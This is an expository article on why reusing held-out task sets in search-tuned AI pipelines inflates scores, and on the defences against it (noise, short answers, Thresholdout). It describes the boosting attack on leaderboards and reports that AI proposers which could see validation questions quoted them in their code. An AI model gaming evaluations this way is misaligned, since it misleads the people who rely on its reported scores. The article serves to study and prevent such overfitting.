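# Reusing held-out task sets when AI pipelines are tuned by search

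## What does a held-out score certify, and how does searching on it undo that?

An AI pipeline is a system that uses one or more AI models to attempt tasks. It consists of the models, their prompts, the tools they can call and the control code that connects these parts. Some papers call everything except the model weights the "harness". Changing a prompt or tool can affect results substantially, so developers tune pipelines, and much of this tuning is now done by search. A search is an outer loop in which people, an algorithm or an AI agent propose candidate pipelines, score them on a set of tasks and keep those that score well.

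Whoever runs a search wants to know how the winning candidate will do on new tasks. The classical holdout method estimates this by setting some tasks aside during development and scoring the finished product on them once. A search instead scores every candidate on the same tasks, and each score carries a little information about those tasks into the next proposal. After enough rounds, much of the winner's score may reflect chance features of that one task set. Researchers call the general problem adaptive data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyzed it mathematically for statistics and machine learning in general, years before searches over AI agents became common.

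### The task sets and the scores

As a running case, take a team whose pipeline repairs faults in software. Each task is a faulty program with hidden tests, and an attempt either passes the tests or fails them. The team splits its tasks into three sets:

- The search set is open. The search may read the tasks, the pipeline's attempts and the results, and it uses them the way machine learning uses training data.
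- The validation set holds 500 tasks whose contents the search cannot inspect. The search submits candidates, gets feedback on each (normally the fraction of the 500 that it passed) and chooses among candidates on that basis.
- The sealed test set stays unused until the search has ended.

"Held-out set" covers both the validation set and the sealed test set, since the search can look inside neither.

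Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran searches of this kind in *VERSE*. One AI model read a second model's failed attempts at 110 training tasks, all issues from public code repositories, and rewrote the second model's prompts, tools and control code over several rounds. Scores on another 50 tasks, the validation set, determined which version was kept. The final score came from 108 newer tasks.

A query is one request to a held-out set for feedback on one candidate. The candidate's empirical score is its average on the tasks in the set. Its true score is its expected score on a fresh task from the distribution that produced the set. If a candidate passes 290 of the set's 500 tasks but would pass only 54% of fresh ones, its empirical score is 58%, its true score is 54%, and its overfitting gap is the difference, 4 points. The team sees the empirical score but cares about the true one, so a held-out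 score is useful only to the extent that it predicts the true score.

### One candidate, and two hundred fixed in advance

For a candidate that the team chose without any information from the 500 tasks, the link is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities. With n tasks and a tolerated error ε,

Pr( |empirical score − true score| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

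Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.061 for n = 500. With 95% confidence, the true score lies within about 6.1 points of the empirical one. This margin is somewhat wide because the inequality holds for any pipeline and any true score. Near a true score of 50%, the normal approximation gives a 95% margin of 4.4 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many tasks.

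A held-out score certifies a candidate's performance only if the tasks are drawn independently from the distribution of interest and the candidate does not depend on which tasks were drawn. The candidate may depend on the search set to any degree, since, as Dwork and colleagues point out, the holdout estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout data.

Now suppose the team writes down 200 candidates before scoring any of them, for instance every combination on a grid of prompts, temperatures and retry limits. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) combines this bound with Hoeffding's inequality in the standard way. For k candidates fixed in advance, the probability that any empirical score differs from its true score by more than ε is at most 2k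 · exp(−2nε²). With k = 200 and n = 500, the 95% margin becomes √(ln 8000 / 1000), or about 9.5 points, and it holds for all 200 candidates at once.

Scoring two hundred times as many candidates widened the margin by only a little over half, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. Even 20,000 candidates would widen it to just 11.7 points. If a search only scored a long list of candidates written in advance, a few hundred tasks would be enough to evaluate many of them.

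### The winner's curse

The best candidate's score can be systematically too high and still fall within the 9.5-point margin. Suppose the 200 candidates are independent and each has a true score of exactly 50%. Each empirical score then scatters around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 points. The largest of 200 independent standard normal variables is 2.75 on average, so the highest score the team sees will be about 50 + 2.75 × 2.24 = 56.1%, although that candidate's true score is 50%. (This 6.1-point difference matches the single-candidate margin above only by coincidence.) Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most.

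The winner's curse appears with only a few candidates and grows slowly as more are added. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum as 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, or 2.3 and 4.0 points in the running case. Many texts use the shortcut √(2 ln k) for k candidates, but this is a large-k approximation that is still too high at k = 200, where it gives 3.26 standard deviations, or 7.3 points.

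Selection also inflates scores when a search compares only two pipelines at a time. Many searches keep one current pipeline and accept a change whenever the changed version scores better. Hu and Tang calculate that a change that truly lowers the score by one standard error of the measured difference is accepted about 16% of the time. When it is accepted, its measured effect exceeds its true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the change alters the outcome on a fifth of the 500 tasks, a standard error is 2 points. A change that lowers the true score by 2 points is then logged, if accepted, as an average gain of about 1 point.

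Candidates in a real search differ in quality and are related to one another, and both facts reduce the inflation. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) computed the inflation for two independent systems with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The higher of the two measured scores overstates that system's true score by 1.25 points on average, and in their simulation the worse system won 43% of the time. When the true scores are ten points apart, the overstatement falls below a hundredth of a point, because the worse system hardly ever wins.

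Similarity among candidates reduces the inflation. If all 200 candidates are rewordings of one prompt and the 500 tasks happen to be easy for that kind of pipeline, all 200 scores rise together. Choosing the highest score selects only for the luck that candidates don't share. If the scores have pairwise correlation ρ, the standard deviation of this unshared luck is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total, and the expected inflation shrinks by the same factor. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a large photo-labelling benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the classifiers' accuracy of roughly 76%, this amounts to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation in the running case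 from 6.1 points to 3.9.

Luck in the draw of tasks can inflate the top score on a public leaderboard. Xu and colleagues estimated this inflation for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using results from 173 systems. They resampled the tasks thousands of times, re-ranked the systems on each resample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the resample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling, they estimated that the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, were inflated by 0.9 points. If the 173 systems had been independent and equally good, the expected inflation would have been close to 5 points. The 0.9-point estimate doesn't include anything developers gained by tuning their systems to the benchmark.

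The certificate still holds despite this inflation. The union bound applies to all 200 fixed candidates at once, so it covers whichever one scores highest, and the expected inflation of 6.1 points is within its 9.5-point margin. A team that knew its search only compared fixed candidates could report the winner's score with this wider margin and would need no further correction.

### When candidates depend on earlier answers

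Searches are usually adaptive, meaning that later candidates depend on the answers to earlier queries rather than coming from a fixed list. For example, if candidate 1 scores 52%, the search might keep its planning prompt and rewrite the tool descriptions, whereas at 48% it would have dropped the planning prompt and tried something else. According to Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, once a team modifies its model after seeing a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, which violates the assumption behind the method.

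Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate fixed before the tasks are drawn. In an adaptive search, the second candidate can depend on the draw, since a different 500 tasks would have produced a different first answer and perhaps a different second candidate. Summing the failure probabilities over the 200 pipelines the search submitted does not solve this, because those 200 also depend on the draw. A valid union bound has to cover every candidate the search could have submitted, under any answers it could have received.

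That list is long because a score on n tasks can take n + 1 values. Mania and colleagues calculate that a search following a fixed rule therefore has up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible candidates for its k-th query. With 500 tasks, there are up to 501 possible candidates for the second query, 251,001 for the third, and about 2 × 10²⁴ for the tenth. With that many candidates, the union bound gives a 95% margin of 24 points after ten queries. After 200 queries the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound no longer rules out any score.

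If someone scores a pipeline on the sealed test set, dislikes the result and returns to tuning, the set becomes a validation set, even if it is still called a test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that organisers of repeated challenges keep several test sets and use the old one for validation after each round.

A useless upper bound does not prove that anything goes wrong, since the bound may be crude and the true gap small. But even a single adaptive step can mislead badly. In a 1983 simulation that Dwork and colleagues describe, David Freedman generated data in which the explanatory variables had no relation to the outcome. He kept the variables that looked significant and fitted a regression to them on the same data, and the standard tests reported significant relationships. Blum and Hardt give a similar construction for held-out scores that shows how large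 the gap can get.

### The boosting attack

Let the 500 tasks for the moment be yes/no questions with a hidden answer key, and let a candidate be simply a list of 500 answers. The attacker has no knowledge of the subject and does not read the questions. The attack of Blum and Hardt proceeds as follows:

1. Write k answer lists by flipping a fair coin for every answer.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
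3. Discard the lists that scored below one half.
4. Build a final list by majority vote: for each question, give the answer that most of the surviving lists give.

Every list in step 1 has a true score of 50%, and so does the final one, because on fresh questions a vote among coin flips is another coin flip. But on the 500 questions in the set, each surviving list does slightly better than chance, because step 3 selected it for that, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The attack is named after boosting, a machine-learning term for combining many weak predictors into a strong one.

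A random list's empirical score is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). About k/2 of the lists score above one half and survive. A normal variable that falls above its mean is, on average, √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations above it. So a surviving list is right on any given question in the set with probability about 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

Consider the vote on one question. There are m = k/2 voters, and each is right with that probability. The number of correct votes exceeds m/2 by 0.4m/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √m/2. Dividing the one by the other gives 0.8 · √(m/n), and the majority is right when a standard normal variable falls below this value. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and putting k/2 back for m,

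reported accuracy ≈ Φ( 0.8 · √(k / 2n) ).

For n = 500 and k = 100, the argument is 0.8 × √0.1 = 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. A hundred blind submissions therefore yield a list that scores about 60% on the validation set and 50% on anything else. The formula is approximate because it replaces the binomial distributions of scores and votes with normal ones and treats the number of survivors as exactly half of k. It therefore describes the average attack and is least reliable when few lists survive.

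The table sets this beside the results for fixed candidates, in points, for 500 tasks and true scores of 50%.

| Queries (k) | 95% margin, k candidates fixed in advance | Expected gap, best of k independent candidates | Expected gap, boosting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 29 |

At ten queries, the vote's gap is no larger than the gap from picking the list that scored highest by chance. By a hundred queries, the vote's average gap has passed the margin that should cover 95% of cases. After that, the two columns diverge quickly, because the gap from picking the best of k lists grows with √(ln k) and the vote's gap grows with √k. For small gaps, the formula reduces to about 0.23 · √(k/n), so doubling the gap takes four times as many queries.

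Blum and Hardt prove that growth at the rate √(k/n) occurs with probability at least 2/3, and that it survives imprecise answers: errors of up to 1/√n in each reported score, which is 4.5 points for 500 tasks, do not prevent it. Rounding the scores to a few decimals, as competition sites did, is therefore no defence. They also ran the attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which fed the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score of the voted list kept improving with the number of submissions, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. (The Ladder, their own scoring rule, showed only a small bias under the same attack.)

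The attack is hardly adaptive. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) observe in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that in attacks of this type the queries are independent of one another, and only the final candidate uses the answers. The union bound holds for the first k lists, and all the overfitting is in the last one, which nobody could have written down before seeing those answers.

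### Submitting labels and submitting pipelines

The attacker above chooses an answer to every question and can make each choice by coin flip. A search over pipelines can't choose individual answers; it can only submit a program, which then passes some tasks and fails others. Coin-flip guessing also has no equivalent in the software case, because a random patch almost never passes the tests, let alone half the time.

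The number of possible answers matters even for attackers who do submit labels. Feldman and colleagues show that with m possible answers per question, the number of queries needed for a given gap grows at least in proportion to m in the worst case. They attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels. Their best method used a good existing classifier's predictions to narrow the choice of labels, and it gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, compared with the 7 points given by the formula for yes/no questions with the same numbers of images and queries. They suspect that a well-meaning practitioner is less likely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

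I would not conclude that pipelines are immune, though.

 

Suppose the team has two prompts. Both succeed on 200 of the 500 tasks, both fail on another 200, and exactly one succeeds on each of the remaining 100. A pipeline can route each task to either prompt by some feature of the task's text. If the feature is irrelevant, the routing is a coin flip on the 100 disputed tasks, and the attack works on those. With 100 random routing rules and a vote among the rules that are kept, the formula gives Φ(0.8 × √(100/200)), or about 71 disputed tasks right, compared with 50 by chance. The reported score rises from 50% to about 54%, while the true score stays the same. This can happen unintentionally when a search tries many small rules such as "if the issue mentions a timeout, use the second prompt", keeps those that raised the validation score and merges them. That search follows much the same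 procedure, except that some of its rules may also be good ones.

Random variation between runs weakens the effect, since part of each score then reflects the run rather than the tasks. More detailed feedback strengthens it. A competition returns one number per submission, whereas the optimizer of Wang and colleagues also receives the identifiers of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke. A score on 50 tasks has 51 possible values, while a full list of which tasks passed has 2⁵⁰. Wang and colleagues withhold the content of the validation tasks and the attempts at them, but still warn that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy, because it is used both to guide the edits and to select the winner. Unlike a list of labels, a program can also contain text, including text from the validation tasks. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), a study of searches over video-understanding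 pipelines, AI proposers that could see the wording of validation questions quoted it in their code more often than chance would explain.

Most candidates in an honest search are edits of one another, meant to do the task better, which keeps the typical gap well below the worst case. The size of the gap still varies a great deal. Replication studies cited by Mania and colleagues found little or no adaptive overfitting on long-used image benchmarks, while Hu and Tang's loops, which reused 16 validation items, ended with validation accuracy 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy.

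## Why does limiting what the search learns keep a held-out set valid?

A search learns about the validation tasks only through the answers to its queries, and the boosting attack used only those answers. A team can therefore limit what the answers reveal without having to predict how its search will reason. Researchers have worked out two ways of doing this. One keeps the answers short enough to limit the number of possible transcripts, where a transcript is the full list of answers given during a search. The other adds random noise to the answers so that no single task has much influence on them.

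### Counting the possible transcripts

Suppose the team answers each query with one bit that indicates whether the new candidate beats the current best. After b queries, there are at most 2^b possible transcripts of answers. If everything that doesn't come from the validation set is fixed, including the search set and the AI models' random seeds, each transcript leads to exactly one final candidate, so there are at most 2^b possible final candidates. The team could in principle have listed them all before drawing the 500 tasks, so the union bound for fixed candidates applies to that list.

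Dwork and colleagues prove a general version. Let S be the randomly drawn held-out set and A(S) the transcript that results from it, which takes values in a finite set Y. For each possible transcript y, let R(y) be the collection of misleading held-out sets, meaning those on which the candidate built from y has an empirical score far from its true score. If Pr(S ∈ R(y)) ≤ β for every fixed y, then

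Pr( S ∈ R(A(S)) ) ≤ |Y| · β.

The proof uses a union bound. If S is misleading for the transcript that occurred, it is misleading for at least one y in Y. The probability of that is at most the sum of Pr(S ∈ R(y)) over all y in Y, which is at most |Y|β because each term is at most β. The bound holds even if the search is adaptive, because the sum includes every transcript that could have occurred.

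Hoeffding's inequality supplies β = 2 · exp(−2nα²) for a margin of α. (The margin is α from here on, because the privacy literature uses ε for something else.) Putting in |Y| = 2^b and allowing a 5% chance of failure gives

α = √( (b · ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n) ).

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies a bound of this form to AI agents that do machine-learning research. In the running case, the tenth candidate can depend on nine earlier answers. Its margin is 10 points when each answer is one bit, compared with 24 points when each is an exact score, which carries up to 9 bits.

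The bound depends on the number of possible transcripts, which can be far below the maximum for a given number of queries. Two hundred one-bit answers can form 2^200 transcripts, but if the team stops the search after the fifth "yes", only about 2.6 billion are possible, and 32 bits are enough to identify one. Much of the Ladder's strength comes from this reduction.

A team can also bound overfitting by counting the possible descriptions of the final candidate. Bertran and colleagues have one agent search with a validation set, compress its strategy into a short message, and pass it to a new agent that has seen no validation feedback. The number of possible messages limits how much the new agent's candidate can overfit, however long the original search was. This bound doesn't directly cover the first agent's own candidate. It is also loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally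 likely, although the agents write in a narrow technical shorthand.

The description-length argument doesn't require noisy answers, and R(y) can stand for any kind of failure that is rare for each fixed transcript. Its weakness is that each answer adds bits to the transcript. With one-bit answers of either kind, the margin grows as √(k/n), so the number of queries a set can answer within a given margin grows only in proportion to n.

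### Answers that barely depend on any one task

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item, and for every set E of possible outputs,

Pr( M(S) ∈ E ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(S′) ∈ E ) + δ.

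The case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. In the running example, the items are tasks, and E could be the event that the search ends with a particular pipeline. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one of the 500 tasks for another multiplies the probability of that event by at most 1.105. A positive δ allows a small additional increase.

The definition concerns probabilities because keeping the answers themselves close would not be enough. Replacing one task changes an exact score by at most 1/500, but if a search drops its planning prompt whenever the score falls below 52%, that small change can make it take an entirely different path. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) solves this problem by requiring the output's whole distribution to be stable. If the score carries enough noise, replacing a task only slightly changes the chance of a score below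 52%.

Differential privacy has two properties that make it suitable for searches:

- Post-processing preserves it. Any computation on a private output, by any method, is private with the same ε and δ, provided it doesn't touch the dataset again.
- It composes adaptively. If each of k answers is private, the whole transcript is private with a larger ε and δ, even when each query depends on the earlier answers.

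Post-processing preserves privacy, so the team doesn't need to understand its search. An AI agent can analyze the noisy scores however it likes and write any code, and its final pipeline is still a private function of the validation set. The guarantee fails if the agent has any other access to the set, such as a log file that lists which tasks passed.

Composition determines the price. In the simplest version the values of ε add up, so 200 answers with ε = 0.001 each have a total of 0.2. A sharper theorem, which Dwork and colleagues quote from the privacy literature, gives

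total ε = √( 2k · ln(1/δ′) ) · ε + k · ε · (e^ε − 1),

at the cost of adding δ′ to the total δ. With δ′ set to one in a million, the 200 answers now have a total ε of about 0.075. The saving comes from cancellation. Some answers make a given task look more likely to be in the set and others make it look less likely, so the evidence accumulates like the steps of a random walk, at a rate of √k.

### Why a private search cannot fit its sample

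*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof that privacy limits overfitting. Suppose the whole search is (ε, δ)-private and ends with a candidate q, which scores q(x), between 0 and 1, on a task x.

1. Take one task x from the validation set. Averaged over all 500 tasks, the expected value of q(x) is the candidate's expected empirical score.
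2. Imagine replacing x with a newly drawn task before the search begins, and let q′ be the candidate that the search then finds. By privacy, the expected value of q(x) is at most e^ε times that of q′(x), plus δ.
3. The search that produced q′ never met x, so x is a fresh task for q′. The expected value of q′(x) is therefore the expected true score of q′.
4. The altered set is also a random draw of 500 tasks, so q′ has the same expected true score as q. The expected empirical score of q thus exceeds its expected true score by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

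For a total ε of 0.075, the expected overfitting gap is at most about 7.8 points. The gap for the voted list in the boosting attack can exceed this limit only because exact scores aren't private. The list leans towards the right answer on each question in the set, so replacing a question would change how it leans.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) describes this result as folklore that specialists credited to Frank McSherry. The result limits the average gap over many draws of the tasks, but a team has only one draw. An average of 7.8 points could mean no gap on most draws and a very large one on a few. To report a confidence interval, the team needs to know that large gaps are rare.

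### From the average gap to a guarantee for every answer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues circulated the first such result in 2014 and published it in 2015 in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They called it a transfer theorem: if a mechanism answers queries privately, and its answers are close to the empirical scores on the sample, then with high probability they are also close to the true scores on the distribution.

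The proof compares high powers of the empirical score with the same powers computed on a fresh dataset. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), a set of n ≥ 12 · ln(4/β)/α² tasks and ε ≤ α/2 keep the gap between a privately chosen candidate's empirical and true scores below α with probability 1 − β. A 10-point margin at 95% confidence then requires about 5,300 tasks, compared with 185 under Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed candidate. When δ is positive, the proof requires it to be as small as about 10^−88 in the same example. This requires more noise, and the number of tasks needed for k answers grows as √k/α^2.5.

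Bassily and colleagues removed most of this overhead. They imagine a "monitor" that runs the whole search many times on separate datasets, has access to the true scores, and returns the worst answer from all the runs. The monitor only processes private outputs, so it is private too. If each run had even a small chance of a bad answer, the monitor would probably find one, and the answer it returned would have a large gap on average. A version of the swapping argument shows that the average gap can't be that large, so bad answers must be rare in every run. δ then only needs to be on the order of α · β, or 0.005 in the example, and the number of tasks falls to the order of √k/α². The same proof covers any statistic that changes by at most 1/n when one item changes, such as the highest score among several candidates.

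These improvements had little practical effect. Jung and colleagues point out that a team can always split its data into k parts and use a fresh part for each query. Even with optimised constants, the monitor argument improved on this simple method only for enormous datasets.

Their own proof uses a different thought experiment, which redraws the held-out set from its posterior distribution after the search has ended. This distribution covers all the sets that could have produced the transcript, weighted by how likely each is. The redrawn set and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original set and the transcript. Since the answers were close to the empirical scores on the original set, they must usually be close to those on the redrawn set too, even though the mechanism gave them before the redraw. This is possible only if each answer is close to the average score over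 the posterior. A private transcript hardly changes the probability that any given task is in the set, so the posterior average, and therefore each answer, is close to the true score.

Adding the two halves gives their theorem. Suppose the transcript is (ε, δ)-private and, with probability 1 − β, every answer is within α of the empirical score. Then for any positive c and d, every answer is within

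α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the true score, except with probability β/c + δ/d. The growth rate is the same as in Bassily and colleagues' theorem, but the constants are much better, and the method overtakes data splitting at far smaller dataset sizes.

### Adding noise to every score

The simplest private mechanism reports the exact score plus random noise. Laplace noise with scale s has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/s), where z is the noise added. Replacing one of the n tasks moves the exact score by at most 1/n, which changes the probability density of any reported answer by a factor of at most e^(1/(ns)). One answer is therefore private with ε = 1/(ns). On 500 tasks, noise with a scale of 2 percentage points (s = 0.02) gives ε = 0.1.

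Over k queries, the sharper composition theorem gives a total ε of roughly √k/(ns), if one ignores constants and logarithms. A reported score can be wrong because of the noise, by about s, and because the candidate has overfitted, by about the total ε:

error ≈ s + √k/(ns).

Less noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = k^(1/4)/√n, which gives an error on the order of k^(1/4)/√n. With exact scores, the worst-case error grows as √(k/n). For a fixed tolerance α, the search can therefore make on the order of α⁴n² queries with calibrated noise and α²n with exact scores. Doubling the task set quadruples the number of queries allowed with noise and doubles the number allowed with exact scores.

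The quadratic improvement depends on the √k in the composition theorem, which requires a positive δ. If the values of ε simply added up, the second term would be k/(ns), the best noise level would be √(k/n), and the error would be no better than with exact scores. Dwork and colleagues get this result from pure privacy in *Preserving Statistical Validity*, where the required number of items grows in proportion to k.

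The boosting attack still works when answers have errors of 1/√n, so a token amount of noise is not enough to stop it. The calibrated noise is larger than those errors by a factor of k^(1/4), which is almost 4 for k = 200 queries.

Jung and colleagues' formula for normally distributed noise shows how much the noise level matters at a realistic size. Suppose a set of 50,000 items receives 200 queries, and all 200 answers must be correct within the stated margin with 95% confidence. Noise with a standard deviation of half a point gives a margin of 26 points, because the answers reveal too much about the set. A standard deviation of 5 points gives a margin of 28 points, nearly all of it from the noise. The margin is smallest, at 15 points, when the standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

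Splitting the same 50,000 items into 200 fresh parts gives a margin of 13 points, so adding noise doesn't yet beat simple splitting at this size. With 500 tasks and 200 queries, the formula gives a margin above 100 points whatever the noise level. The n² rate describes what happens as task sets and query counts grow together, so it doesn't by itself make a small validation set reliable.

### The limit at n² queries

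Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first limit on how far a cleverer mechanism could improve on n² in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (2014). Thomas Steinke and Ullman tightened that limit in 2015 to essentially match what noise addition achieves.

Bassily and colleagues summarise a limit that holds if exponentially hard one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert, and much of cryptography rests on similar assumptions. If d bits describe each item, no mechanism whose running time is polynomial in n and less than exponential in d can answer substantially more than n² adaptive queries, even if the answers only need to be within one third of the true values.

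The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were originally a method for tracing pirated copies to the customers who leaked them. The analyst uses accurate answers to identify which items are in the sample, then asks a query for which those items are unrepresentative. Encryption prevents a mechanism with limited computing time from working out a query's values on items outside its sample.

A mechanism with unlimited time can sometimes answer many more queries. In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues show that one algorithm can answer a number of queries exponential in n, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible items. If an item is a set of ten yes/no attributes, there are 1,024 possible items and the algorithm is practical. A software-repair task includes a whole code repository, perhaps millions of bits, so there are too many possible tasks for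 any computer to run the algorithm.

For such tasks, more computing time would not help anyway. Bassily and colleagues cite a second lower bound from the same two papers, which needs no cryptographic assumption. The number of samples must be at least of the order of √k/α or √d/α, whichever is smaller. When d is in the millions, √k is smaller for any search of ordinary length. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) similarly states that, without specific assumptions, no mechanism can answer far more than n² queries, even with unlimited computation.

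These results limit the guarantees that can hold for every possible search. The proofs assume an adversarial analyst who, as Dwork and colleagues note, knows the true distribution of the data, while the mechanism sees only the sample. A team tuning a software-repair pipeline needs a validation set because it doesn't know its candidates' true scores. Its search could safely make more than n² queries if it used the answers in a less damaging way than the adversary does, but proving this would require some assumption about how the search behaves.

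### One measure for both arguments

Whether an answer is short and whether it is private are separate properties. The answer to "Did the candidate pass task 17?" is only one bit, but it isn't private because it fully reveals the result on that task. A noisy score printed to fifteen decimals is long but can be very private. A search may well receive both kinds of answer, such as one-bit verdicts on most candidates and an occasional noisy score, and a guarantee for the whole search has to combine them.

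Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information for this purpose. It measures how far a transcript can shift the probability of any dataset. A procedure has max-information of at most m bits if, for every dataset s and every transcript y,

Pr( S = s | transcript y ) ≤ 2^m · Pr( S = s ).

An approximate version allows exceptions with total probability β. Suppose that, for any fixed transcript, the probability that the held-out set is misleading is at most p. Then the probability that it is misleading for the transcript the search actually receives is at most 2^m · p + β. The factor 2^m plays the same role here as |Y| does in the description-length theorem.

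Transcripts with a limited number of possible values and differentially private answers both have bounded max-information. A transcript with |Y| possible values has at most log₂(|Y|/β) bits, where β is the exception probability. A pure ε-private answer on n tasks has at most about 1.44 · εn bits for any distribution of datasets, and the limit is much lower when the tasks are drawn independently. For example, with 500 tasks, ε = 0.02 and β = 1%, the limit is 1.2 bits if the tasks are independent and 14.4 bits without that assumption. The bits and the exception probabilities add up over the steps of an adaptive search, so a team can use both kinds of answer and track their combined totals.

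Mutual information, the more familiar measure, averages the logarithm of the ratio that max-information bounds. Daniel Russo and James Zou showed in 2016 that it limits the expected overfitting gap. For scores between 0 and 1 averaged over n tasks, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the scores and the choice of candidate. When the search chooses the best of 200 fixed candidates, I is at most ln 200, so the expected gap on 500 tasks is at most 7.3 points, the same figure as the √(2 ln k) shortcut for the winner's curse gives. The bound needs no added noise and also covers selection rules that are neither private nor especially short.

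Mutual information is an average, however, so it can be low even when a mechanism occasionally reveals a lot. A mechanism that publishes the whole validation set with probability 1%, and otherwise reveals nothing, may have low mutual information, yet it makes the set unreliable for one search in a hundred. Dwork and colleagues quantify this risk. Suppose the validation set would mislead about a fixed candidate once in a million draws. If the search chooses the candidate after learning one bit about the set, that chance can rise to 2.5% when the bit is measured as mutual information, but to at most two in a million when it is measured as max-information. Mutual information therefore suits estimates of typical inflation, while a team that wants a confidence interval needs max-information or one of the transfer theorems.

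### What later work changes

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) still reports that the number of samples the best algorithms need grows roughly as √k, and describes this rate as essentially tight. The paper's own topic is when someone can certify the result of an adaptive analysis with less data than the analysis itself requires.

Much of the progress comes from assumptions about the search. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best method depends largely on the number of rounds of adaptivity, which is the length of the longest chain of queries in which each depends on the one before. A search that submits 200 candidates in five batches of 40 has only five rounds. The team can score each batch on a fresh 100 of its 500 tasks, so the search chooses each batch before seeing any results on the tasks used to score it. The 95%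 margin for all 200 candidates is then 21 points. This is wide, but the general bounds for 200 fully sequential queries are too wide to rule out any score with 500 tasks. In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues also give a method that needs data in proportion to the number of rounds, without having to know where each round begins, because it uses up a fresh portion of the data only when overfitting shows.

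Guy Blanc's *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) shows that answers generalise without added noise if each query runs on a small random subsample of the data and returns only a few bits, because the subsampling itself supplies enough randomness. This fits pipeline searches fairly well, since developers often score candidates on random subsets to save money. The search must draw a new subsample for each query, and each must be small relative to the whole set, so reusing one subsample throughout would not qualify.

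Jung and colleagues mention two other ways to get guarantees tight enough to be useful. Tijana Zrnic and Hardt (2019) prove better bounds for analysts who are not fully adaptive. Ryan Rogers and colleagues (2019) let the analyst guess a confidence interval by any heuristic and then check the guess. The resulting intervals are often orders of magnitude narrower than the worst-case guarantees.

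## How does Thresholdout let a held-out set be reused?

Adding noise to every score is wasteful when most scores contain no new information. If a candidate passes 57% of the search tasks and hasn't overfitted them, its held-out score will also be near 57%, and the team only needs to know that the two agree. Dwork and colleagues based the Thresholdout algorithm on this idea. It compares each candidate's average on the search set with its average on the held-out set and releases a held-out score only when the two disagree.

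### The algorithm, with three queries

Before the search begins, the team chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. All the noise is Laplace noise. Thresholdout then works as follows:

1. Draw noise γ with scale 2σ and set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. When a candidate arrives, check the budget. If it is below 1, refuse to answer this query and all later ones.
3. Otherwise, compute the candidate's average on both sets and draw fresh noise η with scale 4σ.
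4. If the averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus η, return the search-set average and leave the budget alone.
5. If they differ by more, return the held-out average plus noise of scale σ, take 1 off the budget, and draw a new γ for the working threshold.

Suppose T is 4 points, σ is 0.5 points and B is 10, and the first γ is +0.6, so the working threshold starts at 4.6. Three queries might go like this:

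| Query | Search-set score | Held-out score | Difference | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 − 0.9 = 3.7 | 57.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 56.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 + 1.2 = 5.8 | 56.0 − 0.3 = 55.7 | 9 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 + 1.5 = 4.7 | 60.0 | 9 |

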